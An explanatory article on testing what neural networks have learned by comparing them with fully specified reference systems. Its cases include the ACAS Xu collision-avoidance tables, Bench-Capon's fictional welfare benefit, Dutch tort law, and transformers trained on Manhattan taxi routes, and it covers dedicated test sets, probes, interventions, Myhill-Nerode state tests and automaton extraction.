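# Checking what a neural network has learned against a known system

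## What does it mean to check a neural network against a known system?

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Some tasks come from a system that people can specify completely, such as a set of legal rules, a board game, a law of physics or an arithmetic operation. The specification determines the right output for every input, and often a correct procedure for reaching it. Researchers can use such a system as a *reference system* by training a network to reproduce it and then comparing the two. They can check the network far more strictly this way than they could check one that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Nobody can fully state the right behaviour for that task, or for most tasks people give to networks, so anyone judging the network has to collect pictures, ask people what they show, and count the mistakes.

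A well-known example from aviation is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu), which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other traffic. Its logic is a very large table. For each combination of distances, angles and speeds, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to replace the table. The table still exists, so anyone can check the network's outputs against it.

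### How a network works and what training does to it

A network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layers between input and output are the *hidden layers*, and the numbers that the units produce for a particular input are the network's *activations*. The activations vary with the input, but the weights and biases are fixed after training and determine the mathematical function the network computes. The most widely used ACAS Xu networks each have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, with about 13,300 weights and biases in total.

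Training starts from random weights. A training program runs the network on examples, uses a *loss function* to measure the gap between the network's outputs and the right answers as a single number, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces this number, repeating the process many times. The choice of loss function determines what kind of agreement training aims for. When Julian and colleagues used ordinary squared error, the network came close to the table's scores but often recommended a different turn, because the best and second-best advisories tend to have nearly equal scores. It kept the table's advice in only 72 to 74 percent of the states that call for a turn. A loss function that penalized errors more heavily when they could reverse the ranking raised this to between 90 and 94 percent.

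The examples matter as well. The *training distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs among them, and an error on a rare kind of input adds little to the total loss. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five ACAS Xu networks with the tables point by point. Where the table advises no action, the networks agreed with it in 92.3 to 98.5 percent of states. Where it requires a manoeuvre, they agreed in 57.4 to 70.0 percent. The no-action states fill a large and fairly uniform part of the table, while the manoeuvres occupy narrow regions with complicated borders, so rarity and difficulty probably both contribute. (These figures are hard to set beside the 90 to 94 percent above, since the two groups worked with tables of different sizes.)

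A language model's accuracy can depend on how common the answer is, even in a task as exact as counting. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text.

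### Why anyone trains a network on a system they already have

One practical reason to check a network against a system that already gives every answer is that the network may be a smaller replacement for it. The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues estimated that anything below 120 megabytes would be small enough, and their network needs 2.4 megabytes. In simulated encounters, it also did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, which they attribute to the network smoothing over the jumps in a coarse grid. A departure from the reference system is therefore not always a fault. It is still a concern in a safety-critical device, and Boniol and colleagues would rather compress the table by a method that keeps every entry exact.

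Other researchers want to study learning itself and don't need the finished network. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* that researchers can generate as many labelled examples as they like from a fully specified algebraic expression, and can choose exactly how the test cases differ from the training cases. With internet text, it is hard even to tell which problems a model has trained on. Researchers also use known systems to test tools for explaining networks, because the right explanation may be available for comparison.

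### The procedure, and two kinds of accuracy

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) applied the whole procedure to part of Dutch tort law, the articles that determine when someone who has done harm must repair it. They first wrote down the law as five conditions over ten yes/no facts, which served as the reference system. They then generated cases and used the reference system to label them. Ten yes/no facts allow 1,024 cases, and the law imposes a duty to repair in 112 of these. Next, they trained neural networks on labelled cases. In one version of the experiment, the networks received 500 examples, drawn so that half involved a duty to repair. These examples covered about 35 percent of the possible cases. Finally, they compared the trained networks with the law.

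The simplest comparison is *test accuracy*, the share of right answers on a fresh sample, usually drawn in the same way as the training examples. Networks with one hidden layer reached 98.5 percent. With a known system of this size, one can also compute the accuracy over all 1,024 possible inputs. The same networks reached 97.2 percent on these. The two figures are consistent if nearly all the mistakes were on cases without a duty to repair. Such cases made up half of the test sample but 89 percent of the full list, so an error rate of about 3 percent among them would produce both figures.

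Neither figure shows which part of the law the networks had failed to learn. To find out, Steging and colleagues built *dedicated test sets*, each made up of cases that a network can all answer correctly only if it has learned one particular condition. The idea goes back to a 1993 experiment by Trevor Bench-Capon. One set tested imputability, which is whether a wrongful act can be attributed to the person who committed it. When it could not, the correct output was 0. The networks with three hidden layers gave 0.875 on average, so they had largely failed to learn the condition.

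### Four things that can match

A small made-up rule for an office door shows what a comparison can and cannot settle. The door opens if the visitor's card is valid and either it is office hours or a guard is on duty. These three yes/no inputs give eight cases. The table also lists how often each case occurs among visitors, and the answers of an imagined network that has learned only the card condition.

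| Office hours | Guard on duty | Valid card | Door should open | Card-only network | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 60% |
| yes | yes | no | no | no | 5% |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 20% |
| yes | no | no | no | no | 3% |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 8% |
| no | yes | no | no | no | 2% |
| no | no | yes | no | yes | 1% |
| no | no | no | no | no | 1% |

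On typical inputs, the card-only network has *input-output agreement* with the rule on 99 visits out of 100, yet it does not use one of the rule's two conditions. A tester can find this by keeping the card valid and varying the other two inputs. The network opens the door in all four of these rows, while the rule opens it in three. A network's outputs can therefore match the rule's on typical inputs even when its dependence on each condition does not. With only eight rows, the tester could check them all, and full agreement would show that both the outputs and the dependence match. The distinction matters once there are too many inputs to list and the tester has to sample.

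Suppose next that a network gets all eight rows right when it receives the three facts one at a time, with the card last. A system's *state* is the information it must keep about its past to determine what can happen next. Before the card arrives, the door has to keep only whether a valid card would open it. Three of the four possible pasts (hours and guard, hours alone, guard alone) therefore lead to the same state. A network may never combine the first two facts in this way. It could store both as they came in and use something like a list of eight answers at the end. Its outputs would then depend on every condition in the right way, but it would have no internal state that matches the reference system's.

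A network with the right state may still differ from the reference system in its *algorithm*, the steps it takes from input to output. One network might count each yes as 1, add the answers about hours and guard, and check whether the sum is at least 1. Another might check the hour first, and check the guard only at night. Both store the same single item. Ito and colleagues give an algebraic example, in which a factorised expression and its multiplied-out form have the same value for every input but are different circuits when treated as step-by-step calculations.

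Ordinary networks also show this gap between behaviour and mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that two models with identical input-output behaviour may compute their outputs in radically different ways, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish accounts that only reproduce a network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate activations, layer by layer.

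Once the network gets all eight rows right for the door, checking its internal state and algorithm makes no practical difference. These checks matter when there are too many inputs to test them all, because they provide evidence about how the network will handle the untested ones.

### Probes and interventions

Comparing states or algorithms means looking at activations, and researchers usually start with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from them. In the method that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes, researchers run the finished network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, label each record with the property of interest, and train a simple classifier to predict the label. A known system makes labelling easy because it supplies the true state for every input. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but it may reflect what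 the probe learned more than what the network did. A common control is to train the same probe on random labels, which it can get right only by memorising, and see how much better it does on the real ones. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. In the door example, a probe for "a valid card would open the door now" would succeed on a network that merely stores both facts, because the probe could combine them itself. A more telling probe would look for something the reference system doesn't need to remember, such as whether the hour or the guard allowed entry.

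An *intervention* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher changes some activations while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Ablation removes a component's contribution, while activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If certain activations in the door network hold its state, then copying them from a night without a guard into a visit during office hours should keep the door shut despite a valid card. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output does not prove that the network had no use for the information, since a second copy or another pathway may have supplied it, and that trying to erase one piece of information can damage others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, use both probes and interventions to define representation.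 By their definition, activations represent a property if a probe can read it from them, if removing it harms the network's performance, and if patching in the wrong value makes the network treat the input as something it is not.

### Marr's levels, and why a full trace explains little

Much of the vocabulary for these comparisons comes from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines. His 1976 working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four levels at which one can describe the nervous system, and his book *Vision* (1982) reduced them to three. The *computational* level describes what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. The *algorithmic* level describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. The *implementation* level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example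 was a cash register. At the computational level, it performs addition, whose laws guarantee, for instance, that the order of the items doesn't change the total. At the algorithmic level, it may add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. At the implementation level, it consists of wires and transistors.

Outputs and conditions belong to Marr's computational level, and state and algorithm belong to his algorithmic level. Mixing up the levels can cause disputes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses Marr's scheme to explain that earlier analyses of networks trained on the same arithmetic operation disagreed because they compared models without specifying the level of abstraction.

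The implementation level of a trained network is fully open to inspection, because we can read every weight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the "straightforward explanation" of an output, which is a complete record of the arithmetic that produced it. Such a record always exists, and it formally proves that the network gives this output for this input. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, the record would contain 13,000 multiplications, but a reader would not learn from it why the aircraft should turn left, or what would happen if the intruder were slightly further away. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) similarly argues that, without some interpretation of the activations, the only algorithm we can name is the network's own run from input to output.

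A trace is not compact, and Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand a system only when they have a compact description of it. They point out that noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. By contrast, nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a Go position, and networks that play Go well reflect that complexity. A reference system helps because it is a compact description that already exists, and researchers can test whether it fits the network. Its usefulness depends on what it specifies. The rules of Go fully determine which moves are legal, so researchers can use them to check a network's predictions of legal moves, but not its judgement of which moves are good.

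## Can a network score 99 percent and still have the rule wrong?

The card-only network for the office door was made up, but trained networks can have the same fault. *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) gave an early demonstration. Bench-Capon wanted to know whether a network could learn to decide legal cases from past decisions alone, and whether its *rationale*, the conditions that justify its decisions, would be acceptable. He invented the law because nobody can judge a network's rationale in a field that nobody fully understands.

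His fictional benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions:

1. The claimant has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is married to the patient.
4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
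6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying there, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The conditions depend on 12 features of a case, five of which are the yearly contributions. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant features, because someone who doesn't know the rules would have to give the network everything on file. He trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on 2,400 generated cases, half of them eligible. On 2,000 new cases, they scored 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 percent.

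He then generated claimants who met every condition except possibly the one about age, varied their age from 0 to 100, and plotted the output, where 1 means entitled. With one or two hidden layers, the output was close to 1 at every age, so a child would have qualified for a pensioner's benefit. The network with three hidden layers responded to age, but its cut-off ages were far too low, and the gap between men and women was 15 years instead of five. Distance did not affect the output of any of the three networks. The only network that responded to age also had the lowest test accuracy, so someone choosing by accuracy would have rejected it.

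### Why ignoring two conditions costs so little

The networks could ignore age and distance and still score highly because of how Bench-Capon generated the ineligible cases. For each condition, he made 200 of the 1,200 ineligible claimants fail it on purpose. His program filled in the other features at random, so most of these claimants failed several conditions. Steging and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in 2021, call this *type A* data and put the average at 4.1 failed conditions per ineligible claimant. A network can classify such a claimant correctly if it has learned any one of the conditions the claimant fails.

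To estimate the effect, Bench-Capon assumed that random values fail any given condition half the time. A network that knows four conditions and ignores the other two gets every eligible case right, along with the 800 ineligible cases designed to fail one of the four it knows. It wrongly accepts one of the remaining 400 only if that case satisfies all four known conditions, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or one in 16. That makes 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 98.95 percent.

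Half is only a rough figure. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, gives the value ranges for their version of the data generator, which allow a closer calculation. Only six of the 32 possible contribution records contain four or more payments, so a random record fails 81 percent of the time. Capital drawn at random between zero and £10,000 is too high 70 percent of the time. A network that has learned every condition except age and distance would get about six cases wrong (400 × 0.19 × 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5) and score 99.8 percent. Bench-Capon didn't publish his ranges, so nobody can say which calculation fits his networks better.

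He also built a harder test, which Steging and colleagues call *type B*. In it, every ineligible claimant fails exactly one condition. Each condition is the sole ground for refusal in one twelfth of all cases, so a network loses 8.3 percentage points for each condition it does not apply. A network that applies exactly four conditions scores 83.3 percent. The table gives the accuracy of a network that applies some conditions perfectly and treats the rest as met.

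| Conditions the network knows | Type A, if random values fail half the time | Type A, with the published ranges | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, capital | 91.7% | 98.1% | 66.7% |
| Contributions, capital, marriage | 96.9% | 99.3% | 75.0% |
| Contributions, capital, marriage, absence | 99.0% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| All six | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the published ranges, two well-chosen conditions out of six are enough for 98 percent on type A.

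Bench-Capon's networks scored 72.25, 76.67 and 74.33 percent on type B. He took this as support for his explanation, but the scores are too low for networks that had learned four conditions. Networks that completely ignored age and distance would have lost 16.7 points, but his lost between 23 and 28, so they must have got something else wrong as well. Contributions are a plausible candidate, since he found the effect of capital and of the two yes/no conditions easy to recover from a network. Steging and colleagues report that two rule-learning programs other researchers later ran on the same benefit also did worst on contributions, and that one of them left the condition out.

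### The replication

Steging and colleagues ran the experiment again with modern software, repeating each set-up 50 times. They used training sets of 2,400 cases, as in 1993, and of 50,000, in case the original networks had simply seen too little data. They also turned Bench-Capon's plots into dedicated test sets of 40,000 cases each. In the pension-age set, every claimant meets the other five conditions, so only age and sex affect the right answer. In the distance set, only distance and the type of patient do. These are the mean accuracies of the networks with one hidden layer:

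| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Pension-age set | Distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 2,400 cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| Type B, 2,400 cases | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| Type A, 50,000 cases | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| Type B, 50,000 cases | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The networks in the top row score about 99 percent on the ordinary test, but on the pension-age set they score below the 57.5 percent that a program would get by refusing everybody. On the distance set, they do as well as a coin toss.

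The ordinary test also ranks the networks in the wrong order. At both sizes, the networks trained on type A score higher on the type A test but learn a much worse rationale. A developer with only a type A test set would have kept the networks that had learned less of the law, with no reason to suspect the mistake.

Networks trained on twenty times as much data, 50,000 type A cases, did better but still did not learn the whole rule. They scored 99.8 percent on type A and between 81 and 83.5 percent on type B, depending on the number of layers. These scores almost exactly match those of the imaginary network that applies four conditions perfectly and ignores age and distance, but the dedicated sets show that the real networks work differently. A network that ignored age would accept everyone in the pension-age set and score 42.5 percent, and one that ignored distance would score 50 percent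 on the distance set. The real networks scored 60 and 64 percent, so they had learned something about both conditions and must have made other mistakes that brought their overall scores down to the same level. A hypothesis about a network's rationale can therefore be wrong even when it fits the overall score very closely.

Networks this small can learn the age and distance conditions. Steging and colleagues tested this with a simplified benefit that has only these two conditions and no noise features. Networks with one hidden layer, trained on type A data, scored 99.7 percent on the pension-age set and 97.8 percent on the distance set. By the published ranges, ignoring either condition in the simplified benefit lowers type A accuracy by roughly 10 to 12 points, whereas ignoring both in the full benefit lowers it by about 0.2. Training reduces errors on the training examples, and in the full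 benefit, learning these two conditions would have removed very few. The simplified version also removed the noise, so this test alone can't show whether the networks missed the conditions in the full benefit because of the noise or because there were so few errors to correct. The bottom row of the table suggests that noise alone wasn't the obstacle, since 50,000 type B cases were enough to teach the networks both conditions nearly perfectly with all six conditions and all 52 noise features in place.

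### Repairing a rationale by changing the training data

The type B rows of the table also illustrate a repair that Bench-Capon had already tried in 1993, when he retrained his networks on cases that failed only one condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80 percent, but the other two reached about 98 percent on type B and kept their 99 percent on type A. Their response to age improved too. They now had the correct five-year gap between women and men, but they accepted women from 45 and men from 50, 15 years too early in both cases.

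A network can score 98 percent despite an error this large because the error affects few cases. Only one in 12 type B cases is a refusal for age alone, and only about a quarter of those claimants fall within the 15-year gap, so the wrong cut-off lowers the score by about two points. In a 2012 commentary on the experiment, Verheij noted that Bench-Capon left the odd ages unexplained and wondered whether a small bug was to blame. The replication suggests a shortage of data instead. When the network was trained on 50,000 type B cases, its cut-offs fell at 60 and 65, the correct ages. Bench-Capon's 2,400 cases included only about 200 refusals for age alone, and these were spread over six decades of life, so few were near the threshold.

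In the replication with 2,400 cases, the repair lowered type A accuracy from 98.97 to 96.13 percent and raised accuracy on the pension-age set by 34 points. With 50,000 cases, the loss in type A accuracy was negligible.

Whether a real benefits office would need the repair depends on which type its files resemble. Bench-Capon leaned towards type B because people who plainly fail most of the conditions are unlikely to claim. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, applies the explanation tools SHAP and LIME to these networks. They consider type A more realistic because its makers control so little of the distribution. Bench-Capon's argument seems stronger for claims that people file themselves. Filling in features at random is also a choice, and it produces applicants such as ten-year-olds with £9,000 in capital. But Bench-Capon conceded that his argument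 assumes applicants roughly know the rules. Someone examining the files without knowing the rules can't check either assumption.

### The same fault in real law

A sceptic could say that Bench-Capon designed his benefit to be awkward. Dutch tort law, which Steging and colleagues tested next, is a fairer case. Under the two articles they used, a person must repair damage if the act caused it, the act was unlawful, and the act can be imputed to that person. If the act broke a statutory duty, the duty must also have been meant to protect against damage of that kind. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from a cause for which the person is answerable by law or by common opinion. Any one of these three facts is enough. (The papers' formulas swap the labels of unlawfulness and imputability, but the sizes of the test sets show that each set tests the condition it is named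 after.)

When the training data covered all 1,024 possible cases, networks with one or two hidden layers got every case right. As Steging and colleagues remark, a lookup table would do just as well in that situation. The networks that trained on only 500 examples are more interesting. They scored lower on the dedicated sets than over all 1,024 cases:

| Hidden layers | All 1,024 cases | Unlawfulness set | Imputability set |
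|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| *A program that always answers yes* | 10.9% | 66.7% | 87.5% |

An accuracy of 91 percent on the imputability set is only 3.5 points better than a program that always answers yes, since yes is the right answer in 112 of the 128 cases, or 87.5 percent. These are the same 112 cases that carry a duty to repair in the full list. The networks had probably seen all of them in training, because their 500 training examples covered 362 different cases, which is exactly the sum of the 112 cases with a duty and 250 without.

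Only the other 16 cases, in which all three grounds for imputing the act are missing, show whether a network has learned the condition. The networks with one hidden layer made about 11 mistakes on the set, presumably all among these 16. About four of the 16 would have been in the training data by chance. The scores are therefore consistent with a network that has memorized the refusals in its training data and accepts nearly all the others among the 16. Networks with two hidden layers made about seven mistakes.

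The mistakes cluster for the same reason as in the welfare benefit example. The two dedicated sets contain 72 cases where the right answer is no, each because of imputability alone or unlawfulness alone. Networks with one hidden layer made about 28 mistakes across all 1,024 cases, about 23 of them on these 72. They made almost no mistakes on the other 840 cases where the answer is no, most of which fail for several reasons.

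The published mean outputs of the networks with three hidden layers, on cases where the right output is 0, need correcting because they don't match the reported accuracies. The means are the earlier 0.875 for imputability, which Steging and colleagues read as an error rate of 87.5 percent, and 0.018 for unlawfulness. If these were error rates, the accuracies on the two sets would be 89.1 and 99.4 percent, but the reported accuracies are 91.5 and 93.0 percent. Neither rounding nor hesitant outputs can explain the six-point gap for unlawfulness. A wrong yes requires an output above 0.5, and enough wrong answers to lower accuracy to 93.0 percent would raise the mean above 0.1. Steging and colleagues repeat both sets of figures in the longer version of the paper without reconciling them.

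The means may come from a single network rather than all 50 runs. The two sets contain 16 and 56 negative cases, and 0.875 is exactly 14/16, while 1/56 rounds to 0.018. The accuracies are more reliable because they agree with the totals over all 1,024 cases. By that measure, the networks with three hidden layers wrongly accepted about two thirds of the cases without imputability and about a fifth of the lawful ones. The conclusion that they had largely missed imputability still holds, but they had not learned unlawfulness nearly as well as 0.018 suggests.

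### A method for testing rationales

Steging and colleagues drew a three-step method from these experiments. First, a developer measures the accuracy of the trained system and continues only if it is high enough. An expert in the field then picks out elements of the desired rationale and designs a dedicated test set for each. Finally, the developer runs the system on these sets and compares its outputs with the correct ones. The researchers liken this to unit testing, where programmers check each part of a program on inputs with known answers. The method needs no access to the system's internals, so it works for any kind of learned model.

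Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, added the repair as a fourth step and tried it on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. Legal experts had already written a model of the article that derives five issues from 32 yes/no facts and finds a violation when all five issues hold. The researchers generated 5,000 cases from this model and scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This measure suits test sets in which one answer is much more common, because a program that always gives the same answer scores 0.

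The networks scored 99.5 on an ordinary test. On the dedicated sets, they scored close to 100 for the three simple issues, but 93.1 and 94.9 for the two complicated ones. The researchers then retrained them on cases in which a finding of no violation always rested on a single failed issue. The two weak scores rose to 98.3 and 99.1. Unlike in the welfare benefit case, retraining did not lower the ordinary score, which rose slightly to 99.9.

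The researchers also damaged the training data on purpose, because court files are often few, contradictory or incomplete. The repaired training set kept its advantage when they removed cases, and the advantage was largest for small sets. It also kept its advantage when they blanked out facts, and when they reversed up to about 30 percent of facts at random. Real errors are unlikely to be random. They acknowledge that related facts may be wrong together, and that an old judgment with correct facts may conflict with current law because the verdict would now be different.

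### What an expert must already know

Bench-Capon could see that his networks ignored age only because he knew that age mattered. He pointed out that someone without this knowledge could not have told that the conditions the networks had found were incomplete. Verheij makes the more general point that the patterns in a set of decisions do not determine the rules behind them. Even the researchers who knew the whole rule wrote dedicated test sets for only two of the six welfare conditions. The type B scores show that at least ten points of the smaller type A networks' errors came from outside those two conditions.

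Bench-Capon also tried to find the rule by looking inside a network. He reversed it so that it took the decision as input and produced the features, then ranked the features by how far they moved from a neutral 0.5. Marriage and absence from the country stood out, but two of the noise features ranked above sex. Distance and type of patient stayed near 0.5 because either value of each is acceptable in the right combination. He concluded that a network may help to test a hypothesis about the rule but is less useful for finding one.

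The repair requires even more knowledge, because to generate a claimant who fails only on age, you have to know all the other conditions. Anyone who knows them all could write the rule as a program, and Steging and colleagues admit that such a program would beat their networks on accuracy, rationale and explanation. The experiments are therefore more useful as evidence about how networks learn than as a method for a benefits office.

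A tester who knows only some of the conditions can still test the network on those. If the tester takes a real claim that met every condition and changes the claimant's age to 30, which fails the age condition, the right answer must be no, whatever the other conditions are. The same method works for any known condition that every successful claim has to meet. It can produce training cases as well as tests, but it can't reveal a condition nobody has thought of.

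In 1999 the legal scholar Dan Hunter raised a different objection. According to Verheij, Hunter praised the experiment's method but held that it had little to do with law, because the training and test cases both came from fixed rules. Courts also deal with new circumstances, landmark precedents and competing values. Verheij grants this, and it does limit what the experiment shows about legal practice. But the experiment needed fixed rules to address the narrower question of whether high accuracy is good evidence that a network has learned a rule.

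With commercial language models, outside testers usually can't see or change the training data, so they can use only the testing half of the method. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, generated puzzles in which witnesses accuse one another of lying. A witness should be believed unless someone credible contradicts them, so in a simple chain the first witness is credible exactly when the number of witnesses is odd. Because a program writes each puzzle afresh, a model can't have memorised the answers. On chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o-mini was right 54 percent of the time, while always answering yes would have scored 52 percent. In a harder version with branching accusations, the right answer was no in 91 percent of puzzles, so the researchers again relied on the Matthews coefficient.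 The seven models they tested date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### What passing a dedicated test leaves open

A dedicated test set can show that a network has missed a condition, but a perfect score is weaker evidence that it has learned one. The pension-age set for the full benefit contains only ages that are multiples of five, so a network that had learned 56 as the pension age for women would give the same answers on it as one that had learned 60. Testing every age would catch this error, but the set would still contain only a sample of the possible values of the other 62 features. Proving that the network matches the rule on every input requires other methods.

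Correct answers at every age from 0 to 100 would not reveal the network's algorithm either. One network might compare age with a threshold, while another might have fitted a separate response to each age range. The two could agree on the whole test set but give different answers for a claimant aged 104.

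## How can one tell whether a network keeps track of the system's state?

The welfare and tort networks received all the facts of a case at once, but many reference systems unfold in steps. A game proceeds move by move and a taxi ride turn by turn, and what may come next depends on the state the earlier steps produced. A network trained on such sequences usually receives only the steps, not the board or the map. There are far too many sequences to test them all, so it matters whether the network has learned to keep track of the state from the steps.

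The simplest systems of this kind are *finite automata*. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols, a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a list of accepting states. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts it if it ends in an accepting state. For example, an automaton that accepts sequences with an odd number of 1s needs two states, even and odd. It starts in even, and each 1 switches the state while each 0 leaves it unchanged.

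The sequences 1 and 111 both lead to the odd state, and from then on the difference between them cannot matter. If a 0 follows, the automaton accepts both. If a 1 follows, it rejects both, and the same holds for every longer continuation. A network that keeps track of parity must therefore treat 1 and 111 alike whatever comes next. The sequences 1 and 11 lead to different states, so at least one continuation must separate them. (Here the empty continuation is enough, since the automaton accepts 1 and rejects 11.)

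In the late 1950s, the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this idea into a definition of state. For a given set of sequences, two sequences are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always produces either two members of the set or none. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognize the set exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. Researchers can therefore test a network for state by comparing continuations, without looking at its activations.

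### Two tests that compare continuations

The usual check on a network trained on sequences is whether its next step is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network has recovered the automaton completely if the next steps it permits are exactly right after every possible sequence. Being almost always right guarantees much less. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the state is the number of discs in each column. A program that picks a column at random, storing nothing about the board, makes a legal move unless it picks a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 percent, of the possible states, so any move the program makes in those states is legal.

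Longer continuations can reveal whether a network keeps track of the state. Suppose the first column has room for three more discs on one board and five on another. Three more discs can go in that column on either board, so only a sequence of at least four discs there can distinguish the two boards.

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after one sequence and checks whether the network also permits every step of them after the other, meaning that it gives each step a probability above 1 percent. The network fails if any step falls short. The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of continuations separating the two states that the network also treats as separating them. Precision is the share of continuations the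 network treats as separating the states that actually do so.

They applied both tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes a whole sequence in parallel through a fixed number of layers, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The map has 4,580 intersections. Since the state consists of the current intersection and the destination, the automaton has about 21 million states. The three networks differed in the routes they trained on:

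| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The first network also produced the shortest possible route 97 percent of the time for pairs of start and destination that were absent from training. The older measures, in the second and third columns, do not reveal a problem.

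A network trained on shortest paths could track the taxi's position exactly and still have low recall, since its training does not reward permitting turns that are legal but pointless. This does not explain the low compression scores, because the best way to continue is the same for any two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination.

The compression test is very strict. If the 30 continuations averaged 50 turns each, one disagreement in every 2,000 turns, scattered at random, would cause about half of the states to fail. The score also depends on the cut-off for counting a step as permitted. In a smaller run, the random-walk network scored 46 percent on compression with the cut-off at 1 percent and 79 percent with it at 0.01 percent, while its distinction scores stayed at 97 percent or above. The two networks trained on shortest paths did badly at every setting that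 Vafa and colleagues tried, although their compression scores also rose as the cut-off fell.

To find out whether the errors were just random, the researchers drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route could not be drawn without it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. The researchers then randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate, and the map drawn from these was much closer to the real one. The network's errors are therefore more than random noise on top of a correct map.

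They also forced detours on the networks by replacing some chosen turns with other legal ones. Replacing 1 percent of turns cut the shortest-path network's share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent, and replacing 10 percent cut it to 8 percent. The random-walk network still completed 74 percent of its routes when detours replaced three quarters of its turns. Its training had included far more ways of arriving at the same corner. As with the type B cases in the welfare experiment, the training distribution strongly affected what the network learned.

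### Extracting an automaton from a network

These tests give a score. For some networks, researchers can go further and write down an automaton that behaves like the network. This is easiest with recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and pass a list of numbers, the state vector, from each step to the next. Everything the network retains about the past must be in that vector. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton by asking a teacher questions, and here the trained network is the teacher. With a network trained on parity, it would go roughly as follows:

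1. The algorithm makes *membership queries*, which ask whether the network accepts a given sequence. The network accepts 1 but rejects 0 and the empty sequence, so there must be at least two states.
2. It extends each state by each symbol. The network accepts 10 and rejects 11, so a 0 keeps the state and a 1 switches it. The algorithm now has a complete automaton with two states.
3. It makes an *equivalence query*, which asks whether this automaton agrees with the network on every sequence.
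4. If not, the answer comes with a *counterexample*. Perhaps the network wrongly accepts 111111. The algorithm finds an ending of this sequence that separates two pasts it had merged, adds a state and returns to membership queries.

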